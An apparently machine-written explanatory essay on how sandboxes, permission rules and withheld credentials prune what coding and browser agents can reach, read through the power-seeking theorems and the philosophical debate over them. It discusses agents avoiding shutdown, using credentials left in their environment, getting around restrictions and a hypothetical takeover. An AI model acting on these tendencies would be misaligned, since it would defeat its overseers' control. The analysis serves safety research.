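# How permissions, sandboxes and tool restrictions limit what AI agents can reach, and what this means for power-seeking theorems

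## AI agents, their permissions and the idea of a reachable state

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results as it works on a task set by a person. It acts through tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. The people who deploy an agent decide what its tools are allowed to access. A developer can restrict the agent to one folder, an administrator can withhold a password, and a user can require their approval before each command runs.

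Restrictions of this kind bear on an argument about AI risk. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in environments with a certain structure, most goals favour actions that keep a range of options open. How far the result applies to a working agent depends on the structure of its environment, much of which people have designed deliberately.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and found that all of them include autonomy, the capacity to act without step-by-step direction. Their own account covers the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. The narrower sense, a language model in a loop with tools, fits the products that companies now sell as agents.

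### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and a short description of the environment, including the current folder. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final reply, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

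Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one small job through the loop of Claude Code, that company's coding agent. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) The session runs as follows:

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The output comes back with three failures.
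2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts, then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model replies in plain text that it has fixed the bug. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The model only produces text, and a separate program turns some of that text into commands. That program, or the operating system beneath it, can block a command regardless of what the model writes. When Claude Code blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

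### Three places where agents work

Coding is the most common use of AI agents so far. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Coding agents often run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where something outside the model enforces limits on files, network and processes. By default, the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lets commands write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved internet domains. OpenAI's Codex has network access turned off by default.

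An agent that operates a web browser has less definite limits on where it can act. It loads pages, clicks, and types into forms on any site the browser can open, and it may complete purchases or bookings there. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and counts five whose main interface is a browser or a whole computer, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

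Thirteen of the 30 were what the index calls enterprise workflow agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow's agent. Businesses use these platforms to automate procedures, with an agent handling some of the steps. Depending on what the business connects, the agent may read customer records, send mail or change database entries. The remaining twelve products were chat applications with extensive tools. They include Claude Code, but the index excluded products that can only write code, so its figures do not measure how common sandboxed coding agents are.

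All three kinds of agent depend on credentials. A credential is a password, key, token or logged-in session that lets its holder act under an identity. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's files on Google Drive through a tool made for Google Drive if the user enables it, through a browser if it has the user's Google login, or by running code if it has an access token. Agents can also use credentials that weren't supplied for the task. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use any files, credentials and network connections in its environment.

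### The coding task as a graph

We can represent what an agent can bring about as a graph, with a point for each situation and an arrow for each step from one situation to another. The standard mathematical form of such a graph is the Markov decision process (MDP), which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has four main parts. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, at the level of detail the model of the environment uses. An action is something the agent can do in a state. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward is a number that measures how good a state is for some goal.

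The first four states in the table below come from the repair of auth.ts. The last two extend Anthropic's example to a developer whose machine also holds the keys to a company's code repository and public server.

| State | What is true in it | Action that leads on | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Three tests fail; the agent has seen nothing yet | Run the tests | Failures seen |
| Failures seen | The test output is in the prompt | Read the two files | Files read |
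| Files read | The code and its tests are in the prompt | Edit auth.ts and run the tests again | Repaired, if the edit works; otherwise still Files read |
| Repaired | All tests pass; the new code exists only on the developer's machine | Push (upload the code to the company's shared repository) | Shared |
| Shared | The new code is in the repository | Run the release script | Live |
| Live | The company's public server runs the new code | None | None |

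The agent may also stop in any state. Stopping leaves the files as they are, so it is an arrow from that state back to itself.

Only one row involves chance, the one for editing in Files read. If the edit works four times in five, the transition probabilities are 0.8 for Repaired and 0.2 for Files read. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For example, once the code is in Repaired, the transition probabilities for a push are the same whether the agent needed one attempt or six.

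Whoever draws the graph decides how finely to divide the states. A more detailed version would include a state in which the agent has weakened the tests and left the bug in place. That state would get the same reward as Repaired if the reward were for passing tests, but a different one if it were for working code.

Researchers who train tool-using models already use similar descriptions. In *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), the state consists of the user's request and the history of actions and results, and an action is either a tool call or a text reply. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), on a family of models from MiniMax, treats everything that handles the model's output, including the program that runs the tools, as part of the environment. Permission rules then belong to the transitions, because they help determine what happens after the model outputs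 a tool call. To determine what an agent can reach, however, a state must include more than the model's input, because a public server can run faulty code without any trace of this in the prompt.

Rewards turn the graph into a problem of choice. They may be sparse. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for instance, the agent receives its reward only at the end of an episode, for completing the task. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward over time. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (2013), in *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, set out the usual way to add rewards up:

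V(s) = R(s) + γ × (the expected value of V in the next state)

Here V(s) is the value of state s under a given policy, R(s) is the reward in that state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the goal gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in Live and nothing elsewhere, then under the best policy the value of Live is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Shared, one step away, has a value of 9, and Repaired, two steps away, has a value of 8.1. The agent earns no reward in Repaired, so all of that state's value comes from the states it leads to.

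### What the agent can reach, and how to take it away

The reachable set contains every state that some sequence of the agent's available actions can bring about with positive probability. From Start, the agent can reach all six states in the example. The set would be the same even if an edit worked only one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues use the same criterion to define the states reachable after an action, and their theorems concern what an agent can reach after taking one action or another.

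Now delete a single arrow, the push from Repaired to Shared. A developer could do this by removing the key to the repository from the machine. Two states become unreachable:

- Shared, because the only arrow into it has gone.
- Live, because every path to it ran through Shared.

Start, Failures seen, Files read and Repaired remain reachable. The release script is unchanged, and the graph still has an arrow from Shared to Live, but the agent can no longer reach Shared. Removing actions or transitions so that some states become unreachable is called pruning. Pruning also changes the values of states, so when the goal is to have the code live, the value of Repaired drops from 8.1 to 0.

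Boutilier and colleagues studied the same effect, but their aim was to make large MDPs easier to solve. In one of their examples, a factory assembles two parts into a third. If the factory lacks the material for either part, no sequence of actions can produce the assembly, and a planner can remove all mention of these parts from the problem. If it has material for only one, that part may still be made, but the assembly remains unreachable. The shortage in this example is part of the starting state, whereas someone can deliberately create such a shortage for an AI agent.

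Pruning can work without a ban on any particular action. Claude Code has a setting that caps the number of rounds in which the model may call tools. According to Anthropic, a cap of two would have ended the auth.ts session before the edit. With that cap, Repaired, Shared and Live are no longer reachable, though the agent still has permission to edit the file. A strict model would include the number of rounds left in each state.

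An arrow can also disappear without making any state unreachable. Suppose the developer has also connected a tool that uploads code to the repository through its own account. Shared and Live are then still reachable after the push command is deleted. This could realistically happen, because the Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers the shell tool that comes with Codex, while tools from outside providers must enforce their own limits. Anyone who wants to make a state unreachable therefore has to find every route to it, and the routes may run through different programs.

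A hard limit makes an action impossible within the system as designed. For example, the machine may have no key to the repository. A soft limit leaves the action possible, but a person or a classifier (a program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones) may refuse it.

A hard limit deletes an arrow from the graph, while a soft limit makes the agent less likely to get through it. If a reviewer rejects nineteen out of twenty pushes, Shared and Live are hard to reach but still in the reachable set. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes a related distinction between the agent's environment, where engineers can set a hard boundary on what it can reach, and measures such as training or instructions, which affect only what the model tends to do.

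The small graph shows why this matters for the theorems. An agent in Repaired might have one of three goals, which reward only Repaired, only Shared or only Live. Under the first goal the agent should stop, and under the other two it should push. Two of the three goals therefore favour the action that opens up further states, and this majority would grow if there were more states beyond the repository. Once the push arrow is deleted, the agent can only stay in Repaired, so it behaves the same way under all three goals even though they still reward different states.

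That answer is less reassuring because the people who restrict an agent's options are often part of the graph themselves. OpenAI explains that in one of Codex's standard settings, the agent works inside its sandbox and asks when it needs to go further, and either the user or a second AI agent reviews the request. Asking is then an action available in Repaired, with some chance of leading to Shared, and the reviewer's decision is another transition. An agent that finds a forgotten credential would also have more transitions available than anyone intended. If most goals favour keeping options open, it remains unclear how much it matters that someone else decides which options exist.

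## The power-seeking theorems and the environments they assume

In the coding example, two of the three possible goals favoured pushing the code, because the push made further states reachable. Turner and colleagues generalised this kind of count into a theorem about finite environments. To do so, they had to define what an option is and what it means for most goals to favour one.

### Visit distributions and POWER

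In their framework an option is a pattern of future visits to states. A discounted visit distribution records how often a policy visits each state from some starting point, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γ^t of a visit. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is in Repaired. It has three options:

- If it stops there, it makes 10 discounted visits to Repaired and none to any other state.
- If it pushes the code and then stops, it makes 1 visit to Repaired and 9 to Shared.
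- If it pushes the code and runs the release script, it makes 1 visit to Repaired, 0.9 to Shared and 8.1 to Live.

To find the value of a policy, we multiply the visits to each state by that state's reward and add the results. A goal that rewards only Live therefore gives the last option a value of 8.1, as before.

POWER measures how good an agent's options are across many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

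Here R is a reward function drawn from a probability distribution. V*(s) is the value of s under R if the agent follows the best policy. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a per-step figure, so POWER does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay where it is has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the coding example with γ at 0.9, Repaired has a POWER of about 0.74. Deleting the push arrow lowers this to 0.5, which is also the POWER of an agent that has shut down permanently.

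### Two rooms and a shutdown

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a start state that has three exits. The left exit leads to a room with a lower and an upper state. The agent can stay in the lower state indefinitely, but from the upper state it must go straight back down. The right exit leads to a similar room, except that the agent can stay in either state. The third exit leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The agent also cannot return to the start from either room.

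With random rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 2/3 in the right room, about 0.59 in the lower state of the left room and 1/2 in shutdown. This ranking depends on the reward distribution. If only shutdown ever gave reward, it would have the most POWER.

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every family of permutations, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because it allows a tie.

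At least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms, state for state, turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left. Different reward functions also remain different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. The argument fails in the other direction because only the right room lets the agent stay in the upper state.

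The general result has two conditions. The visit distributions available after one action must contain a copy of those available after the other, with states relabelled by swapping them in pairs, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states in question. The action with more options is then optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor.

Counting cases shows the size of the effect. The example has eight states, including an entry state in each room that the agent passes through once. There are 56 ways to give one state a reward of 1, another 0.6 and the rest 0. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, going right is better in 24 of these cases, going left is better in 20, and they tie in 12. Going right is better more often because the agent can spend only every other step in the upper left state, so a reward of 1 there adds only 0.5 to the average.

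Shutdown does much worse. It is the best choice in 11 of the 56 cases, while one of the rooms is best in 39. In the other 6, all three exits lead to an average reward of zero. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state if they could remain in others instead. The robot might still pass through the centre of a room without stopping there. But it cannot leave shutdown, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering.

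An action that leads to a state with high POWER is not always optimal. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. The second state leads to only some of the destinations that the first does, but for most goals going through the first is a detour. For a deployed agent, this means that extra access can be useful to have without being worth acquiring under most goals.

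### Conditions on a deployment

For the original theorems to apply to a deployed agent, its situation would have to meet five conditions:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions.
- The agent observes the full state, whereas a coding agent typically sees only its prompt.
- The agent chooses optimally for its reward function.
- Some actions leave more options than others, and the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Irregular randomness in the environment can spoil the match.
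- For the shutdown result, the agent discounts the future very little or not at all. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward of the next state, and the options beyond that state are irrelevant.

"Most" is also a count that gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good ones.

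### Agents that are not optimal

Optimality is an especially unrealistic assumption, partly because an agent cannot use options it does not know about. Turner and colleagues describe a state with an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to outcomes the agent cannot otherwise reach. These outcomes add to the state's POWER under the formula, but an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find them. A credential that an agent has no realistic chance of discovering would be a similar case.

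Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player either dies to a ghost or survives and gets a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the player picks the highest. Of the six ways to assign these values, two favour death and four favour survival. Each assignment that favours death yields two that favour survival, one by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's.

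The theorem generalises this count. If every setting that leads to a small set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead to a larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem also applies to some procedures that aren't maximisers, such as a simple learning algorithm that tries actions and then repeats the one with the best estimated reward, but not to a procedure that always makes the same choice.

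Whether changing the rewards can redirect an agent depends partly on the agent's competence. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards outside that room can't redirect it. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. They wrote that the agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn complex sequences of actions, a reason that weakens as agents improve.

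It also matters whether the procedure responds to outcomes or to the actions themselves. Suppose four of the five possible opening moves kill the player. A procedure that values moves for their own sake would choose a fatal one under most settings, because most of the moves are fatal, while one that values where the player ends up would mostly choose the safe move. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of procedure less concerning but also less useful.

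The theorem requires that for every instruction under which an agent stays within its permissions, there are n others under which it goes beyond them. This is a stronger condition than producing different outcomes for different instructions, which is why an agent that takes its instructions from a prompt looks retargetable in an everyday sense. If training has made an agent respect its permissions whatever its task, it is like the procedure that always makes the same choice, at least in this respect.

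*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) added training to the argument. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns some goal that fits its behaviour in training, and call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could do equally well by learning to reach the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

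Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. The rewards for states it never visited had no effect in training, so permuting them gives another training-compatible goal. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. If there are n such states, then, leaving ties aside, at least n out of every n + 1 training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

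This result also assumes that the agent draws its goal uniformly at random from the set, that no rewards are negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Their model also makes shutdown less attractive from the outset, because it gives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model a shut-down agent keeps receiving it forever.

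### When power predicts a choice

These results all concern particular kinds of environment or decision procedure. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examined how much of the idea holds in a more general setting. His agents move through a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, an agent has access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes). It maximises expected utility, and Tarsney draws its utility function at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out only complete indifference.

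He found that power is a convergent goal in a limited sense. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If that position expands the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

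Few real choices are this simple, because taking one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore also allowed relabelling, as Turner and colleagues did. If the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. It is strictly more likely to if the copy lies inside the larger set without touching its edges.

Many pairs of options still have no ranking, and Tarsney proved that no definition of power can rank them all and also predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two abilities. With four outcomes, the example works out as follows:

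| Ability | Resulting probabilities | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome | 1/3 for each of the others | 1 | 1/3 |
| Make any one outcome likelier | 1/2 for that outcome, 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

We cannot say which ability an agent would choose without knowing how easy it is to please. An agent for which only one outcome is bad wants protection from that outcome, while an agent for which only one outcome is good wants a better chance of reaching it.

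An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would find this attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of little help in predicting what agents will do in a world where many of them hold each other in check. By the same reasoning, the theory gives a clearer prediction about an agent that could gain control of every system it works with than about one choosing between two limited permissions.

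### Thorstad's objections

Tarsney was partly responding to scepticism from other philosophers, including Thorstad in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument.

One of Thorstad's objections is what he calls premise shifting. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe requires that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems support a much weaker claim about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without obliterating its competitors.

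Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that they lack a formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Tarsney suggests part of an explanation. Friends who would all defer to each other about pizza toppings each have complete control over the order, but if agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power depends partly on the others' lack of it. This makes conflict more plausible but does not show that it would be catastrophic, so I think Thorstad's objection succeeds against using the theorems to argue that it would. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that an agent might try to get around its restrictions, because an agent could do that without wishing to disempower humanity.

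Thorstad's next objection is that a simple change to the environment would undo the shutdown result. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If defenders of the theorem accept this conclusion, developers could remove the danger by giving agents a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same, they abandon the counting method behind the shutdown result.

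The best reply is to count the differences that matter to a goal instead of counting states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in one part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends only on how many of each of four kinds of item the player holds. A permutation then rearranges four numbers, however many different screens the game can display. In a count like this, a thousand ways of counting sheep add little or nothing. But the result now depends on which differences matter to an agent's goals, and that can't be determined from the graph alone.

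Thorstad also argues that permutations are "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two main states of the left room at 2 and those of the right room at 1. Most permutations of these values would lead it to avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have had them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and denies that he could easily have had the reverse preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes would create more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

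If the rewards of different states are independent and follow the same distribution, every permutation of them is equally likely. Turner and colleagues show that their inequalities then hold for probabilities, so the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal. Krakovna and Kramar partly cover trained agents by counting only goals that fit the training. However, they still assume a uniform draw from those goals, and Thorstad argues that training may make some far more likely than others. The permutation count is therefore a reasonable starting point when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but we should depart from it when we have evidence about the agent's training.

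### Gallow's doubts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent's desires might be randomly selected and asks what it would then choose. He distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he does not try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

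The theorems partly account for this distinction. Turner and colleagues prove separate results about which states have more POWER and which actions are optimal, and their detour example shows that the action leading to more POWER can fail to be the optimal one. Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. Tarsney replies that his own results, though mathematically simple, have consequences for behaviour, such as the risks an agent would accept to gain power.

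Gallow finds three biases in the choices of an agent with random desires. The agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards surviving or acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

A defender can respond that Gallow's method obscures what many plans have in common. Suppose that a thousand plans begin with acquiring a new tool and only one does not. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, the best plan almost certainly begins with acquiring the tool. Gallow, discussing the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, agrees that this favours plans that seek power, but he also identifies a bias against such plans because they tend to leave more to chance. He does not know which bias would be stronger in a realistic case.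 The second should matter less where actions have predictable results, as many commands in a coding environment do.

### Turner on trained systems

Turner himself has qualified how these results should be used. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he drew on the original paper to argue that maximising an objective is an unnatural frame for aligning a transformative AI. In a footnote to their paper, he and Tadepalli caution that reward functions may not describe a trained agent's goals. Rewards change a network during training, but this does not guarantee that the resulting agent will pursue reward in new situations. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that learned policies tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function used in training.

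In a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner disputed the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. Critics replied in the comments that developers design these algorithms to maximise reward, and that some systems search explicitly for high-reward actions. Turner's post had set aside cases where developers deliberately train an AI to be agentic and autonomous. When a commenter asked about long training on varied tasks with rewards for outcomes, he said it "could be a very bad idea" because it might well produce agency with a broad scope, but added that it still wasn't obvious that this would lead to doom by default.

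That exception covers much of what developers now do to build agents, including the work on strategy-guided exploration described earlier.

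## Describing a deployed agent as a decision process

Every power-seeking theorem starts from a graph whose states, actions and transition probabilities are already specified. A company that deploys a coding agent has a model, some tools, a set of permission rules and a network of machines, which an analyst could turn into many different graphs. The theorems can't be applied to the deployment until someone specifies the states and actions, because "more options" only has a meaning within a particular graph.

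The choice of graph can reverse the prediction. In Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective*, a start state has two exits. One leads down to a single end state, where the agent stays for good, and the other leads right, towards three end states. If rewards are random and the agent does not discount the future, the best end state lies to the right three times in four. But if the single end state is really a million states that look alike to us, the best one is almost certainly below, and going down is optimal for most goals.

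Turner once accepted this as a reason to think that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions, and he wrote the essay to explain why he changed his mind. It also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021), and a commenter called Ofer debated it with him there at length.

### The unread blog

Ofer's original objection concerned a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every node. States equally far from the start have identical trees ahead of them, so if rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, no action leads to more POWER than any other. Adding the blog therefore removes the tendency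 to seek power without changing what the student can do.

Turner answers that the modeller can't add the blog at will, because the agent's developers decide what information it receives as its state and which of its outputs count as actions. For an agent that plays Pac-Man, the states might be game screens and the actions might be numbers that the game reads as moves. If what the agent sees next depends only on the current screen and its latest action, this interface and the rules of the game determine the MDP.

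The claim that death by the red ghost is an enormous number of different states is about the interface, so we can check it. It also implies that a reward function could give each of these deaths a different reward. Turner concedes that most goals would favour dying at once if this were true, but it is false in the actual game.

### A chatbot that can always write another message

Ofer replied with the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. He asked whether that text includes messages the chatbot writes after the customer closes the browser window. If it does, the chatbot can always write another message, and each possible message leads to a different state, so the graph is again a regular tree in which POWER is equal everywhere. Turner agreed and saw no problem with the result, since most goals in this environment do not favour any particular kind of message.

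Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might hack the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner thought that Ofer had switched models partway through the argument. The text model contains no resources, and nothing in it can stop the chatbot from writing, so control over the customer's computer would not give it any new options. If the model instead includes the customer's world and the possibility of shutdown, some messages could take away the chatbot's later choices, so the tree is no longer regular and POWER varies between states.

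Ofer clarified that he had a different state in mind, the position of every atom in an Earth-like world where the chatbot's text simply appears. The states of such a world might still form a regular tree if every sequence of messages leaves the atoms in a different arrangement. But a chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays might get the most reward by writing a message that sets off a takeover.

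Turner answered that this is a single reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. In a regular tree, as many goals favour one message as another. Ofer did not think this count was relevant, because nobody expects an AI's goal to be drawn uniformly from all possible reward functions. He would give more weight to goals with short descriptions. Turner accepted that POWER can use such a weighting, but doubted it would produce a general tendency in this environment.

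### The action log

Ofer then generalized the blog example. If we add a device to any environment that records the agent's actions and affects nothing else, the new graph is a regular tree. If the instrumental convergence thesis does not apply to regular trees, adding the device would make it inapplicable to any environment, which Ofer considered absurd.

Turner accepted the construction and replied that the result depends on which goals we carry over. Suppose most goals in the original environment favour avoiding shutdown. If we keep the same goals after adding the log, their rewards don't depend on its contents, so most of them still favour avoiding shutdown. If we instead assign random rewards to every combination of world and log, most of the new goals have rewards that depend on the log. Such a goal can reward any sequence of actions, for example by giving 1 if the log begins with that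 sequence and 0 otherwise, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

They did not agree. Ofer pointed out that a security camera might record the agent's actions just as well as a log. Turner replied that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is dead, while the log is assumed to continue. Ofer answered that in any deterministic environment whose history can be traced backwards, the state already records past actions, except where different actions have the same effect.

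Turner shows in his reply that an irrelevant log need not change the prediction. However, he does so by restricting the goals, so the interface and the dynamics alone are not enough to predict what an agent will tend to do. He acknowledges this when he adds that the goals people want to give agents are "generally very structured", and that we should therefore still expect instrumental convergence in practice.

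A coding agent's prompt is an action log of the same kind, because it records every tool call and its output. If we treat the prompt as the state and ignore randomness, the graph is a regular tree while the agent runs. Permission rules would then make no difference to POWER, because a blocked push would differ from a successful one only in the text it adds to the prompt. To see what such a rule achieves, we need states that include the company's repository and goals about what happens in it.

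*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes a language model as a decision process. Each state consists of the model's internal representation of its input and side information about the world that the model cannot see. Each action is one token, a word or part of a word. In the paper's example, a user asks how to copy a file. The model may begin its answer with "To", "You" or "In", each of which leads to a different state, and the branching continues until the model ends its message. The environment then determines the next transition, such as the user's reply, and the side information may change too.

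For a coding agent, the side information would include the contents of the repository, which is where a permission rule makes a difference.

### Shimi's objection

Adam Shimi, another commenter on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, agreed that the interface and the dynamics determine the MDP, but argued that this only moves the subjectivity into the choice of interface. A designer could give a Pac-Man agent just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Escaping the ghost would then lead to a single end state, as dying does, so it would no longer count as seeking power.

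Shimi still saw limits on which models are reasonable. Designers want simple models, which counts against recording every action, and they want good performance, which counts against the three-state Pac-Man model. He was willing to believe that the models that reasonably balance these aims are mostly similar and lead to similar conclusions about power-seeking.

Turner replied that the interface need not be unique for the prediction to be objective. Which agents people build is an empirical question, and he proposed to answer it in four steps:

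1. Take the actual dynamics of the environment.
2. Consider the different encodings of states and actions that developers might supply.
3. For each encoding, choose a probability distribution over the goals that developers might assign.
4. Apply the theorems to each case.

He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference to the final predictions, but he did not claim to have shown it.

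For an agent that is already running, Turner's argument is stronger when it comes to actions, because the tools and permission rules are engineering decisions that an outsider can inspect. Shimi's objection is more convincing for states. He noted that it is stronger when an agent observes only part of its environment, as a coding agent does. Two analysts could agree on every permission and still disagree about whether changing one record in a company's database puts the company in a different state.

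### An illustration with twenty end states

The following example is an illustration and does not describe a real product. A coding agent can end its run in 20 different states:

- Stopping without doing the task leads to one end state.
- Finishing the task by ordinary means leads to one of 4 end states.
- Taking a credential that someone left on the machine opens 15 more end states, all of them in the company's other systems.

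Suppose the rewards of the end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, no other state gives a reward, and the agent does not discount the future. Each of the 20 end states is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The probability is 15/20 that the best end state lies behind the credential, 4/20 that it is an ordinary finish, and 1/20 that it is "stop".

Now withhold the credential. Five end states remain, so the probability that "stop" is best rises only to 1/5.

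If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of the starting state is the average value of the largest of k random draws, where k is the number of end states. This average is k/(k + 1), because the draws divide the interval into k + 1 gaps of equal average length and the largest draw lies one gap below 1. Withholding the credential therefore lowers POWER from 20/21 (about 0.95) to 5/6 (about 0.83).

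The table adds two variations. In one, the agent's permissions are broad enough to give it 400 ordinary ways to finish. In the other, there are ten ways to stop, and these can differ in value under a given goal.

| Deployment | End states (stop / ordinary / credential) | Best end state needs the credential | Best end state is a stop | POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential available | 1 / 4 / 15 | 75% | 5% | 0.95 |
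| Credential withheld | 1 / 4 / 0 | 0% | 20% | 0.83 |
| Credential available, broad permissions | 1 / 400 / 15 | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.998 |
| Credential withheld, ten ways to stop | 10 / 4 / 0 | 0% | 71% | 0.93 |

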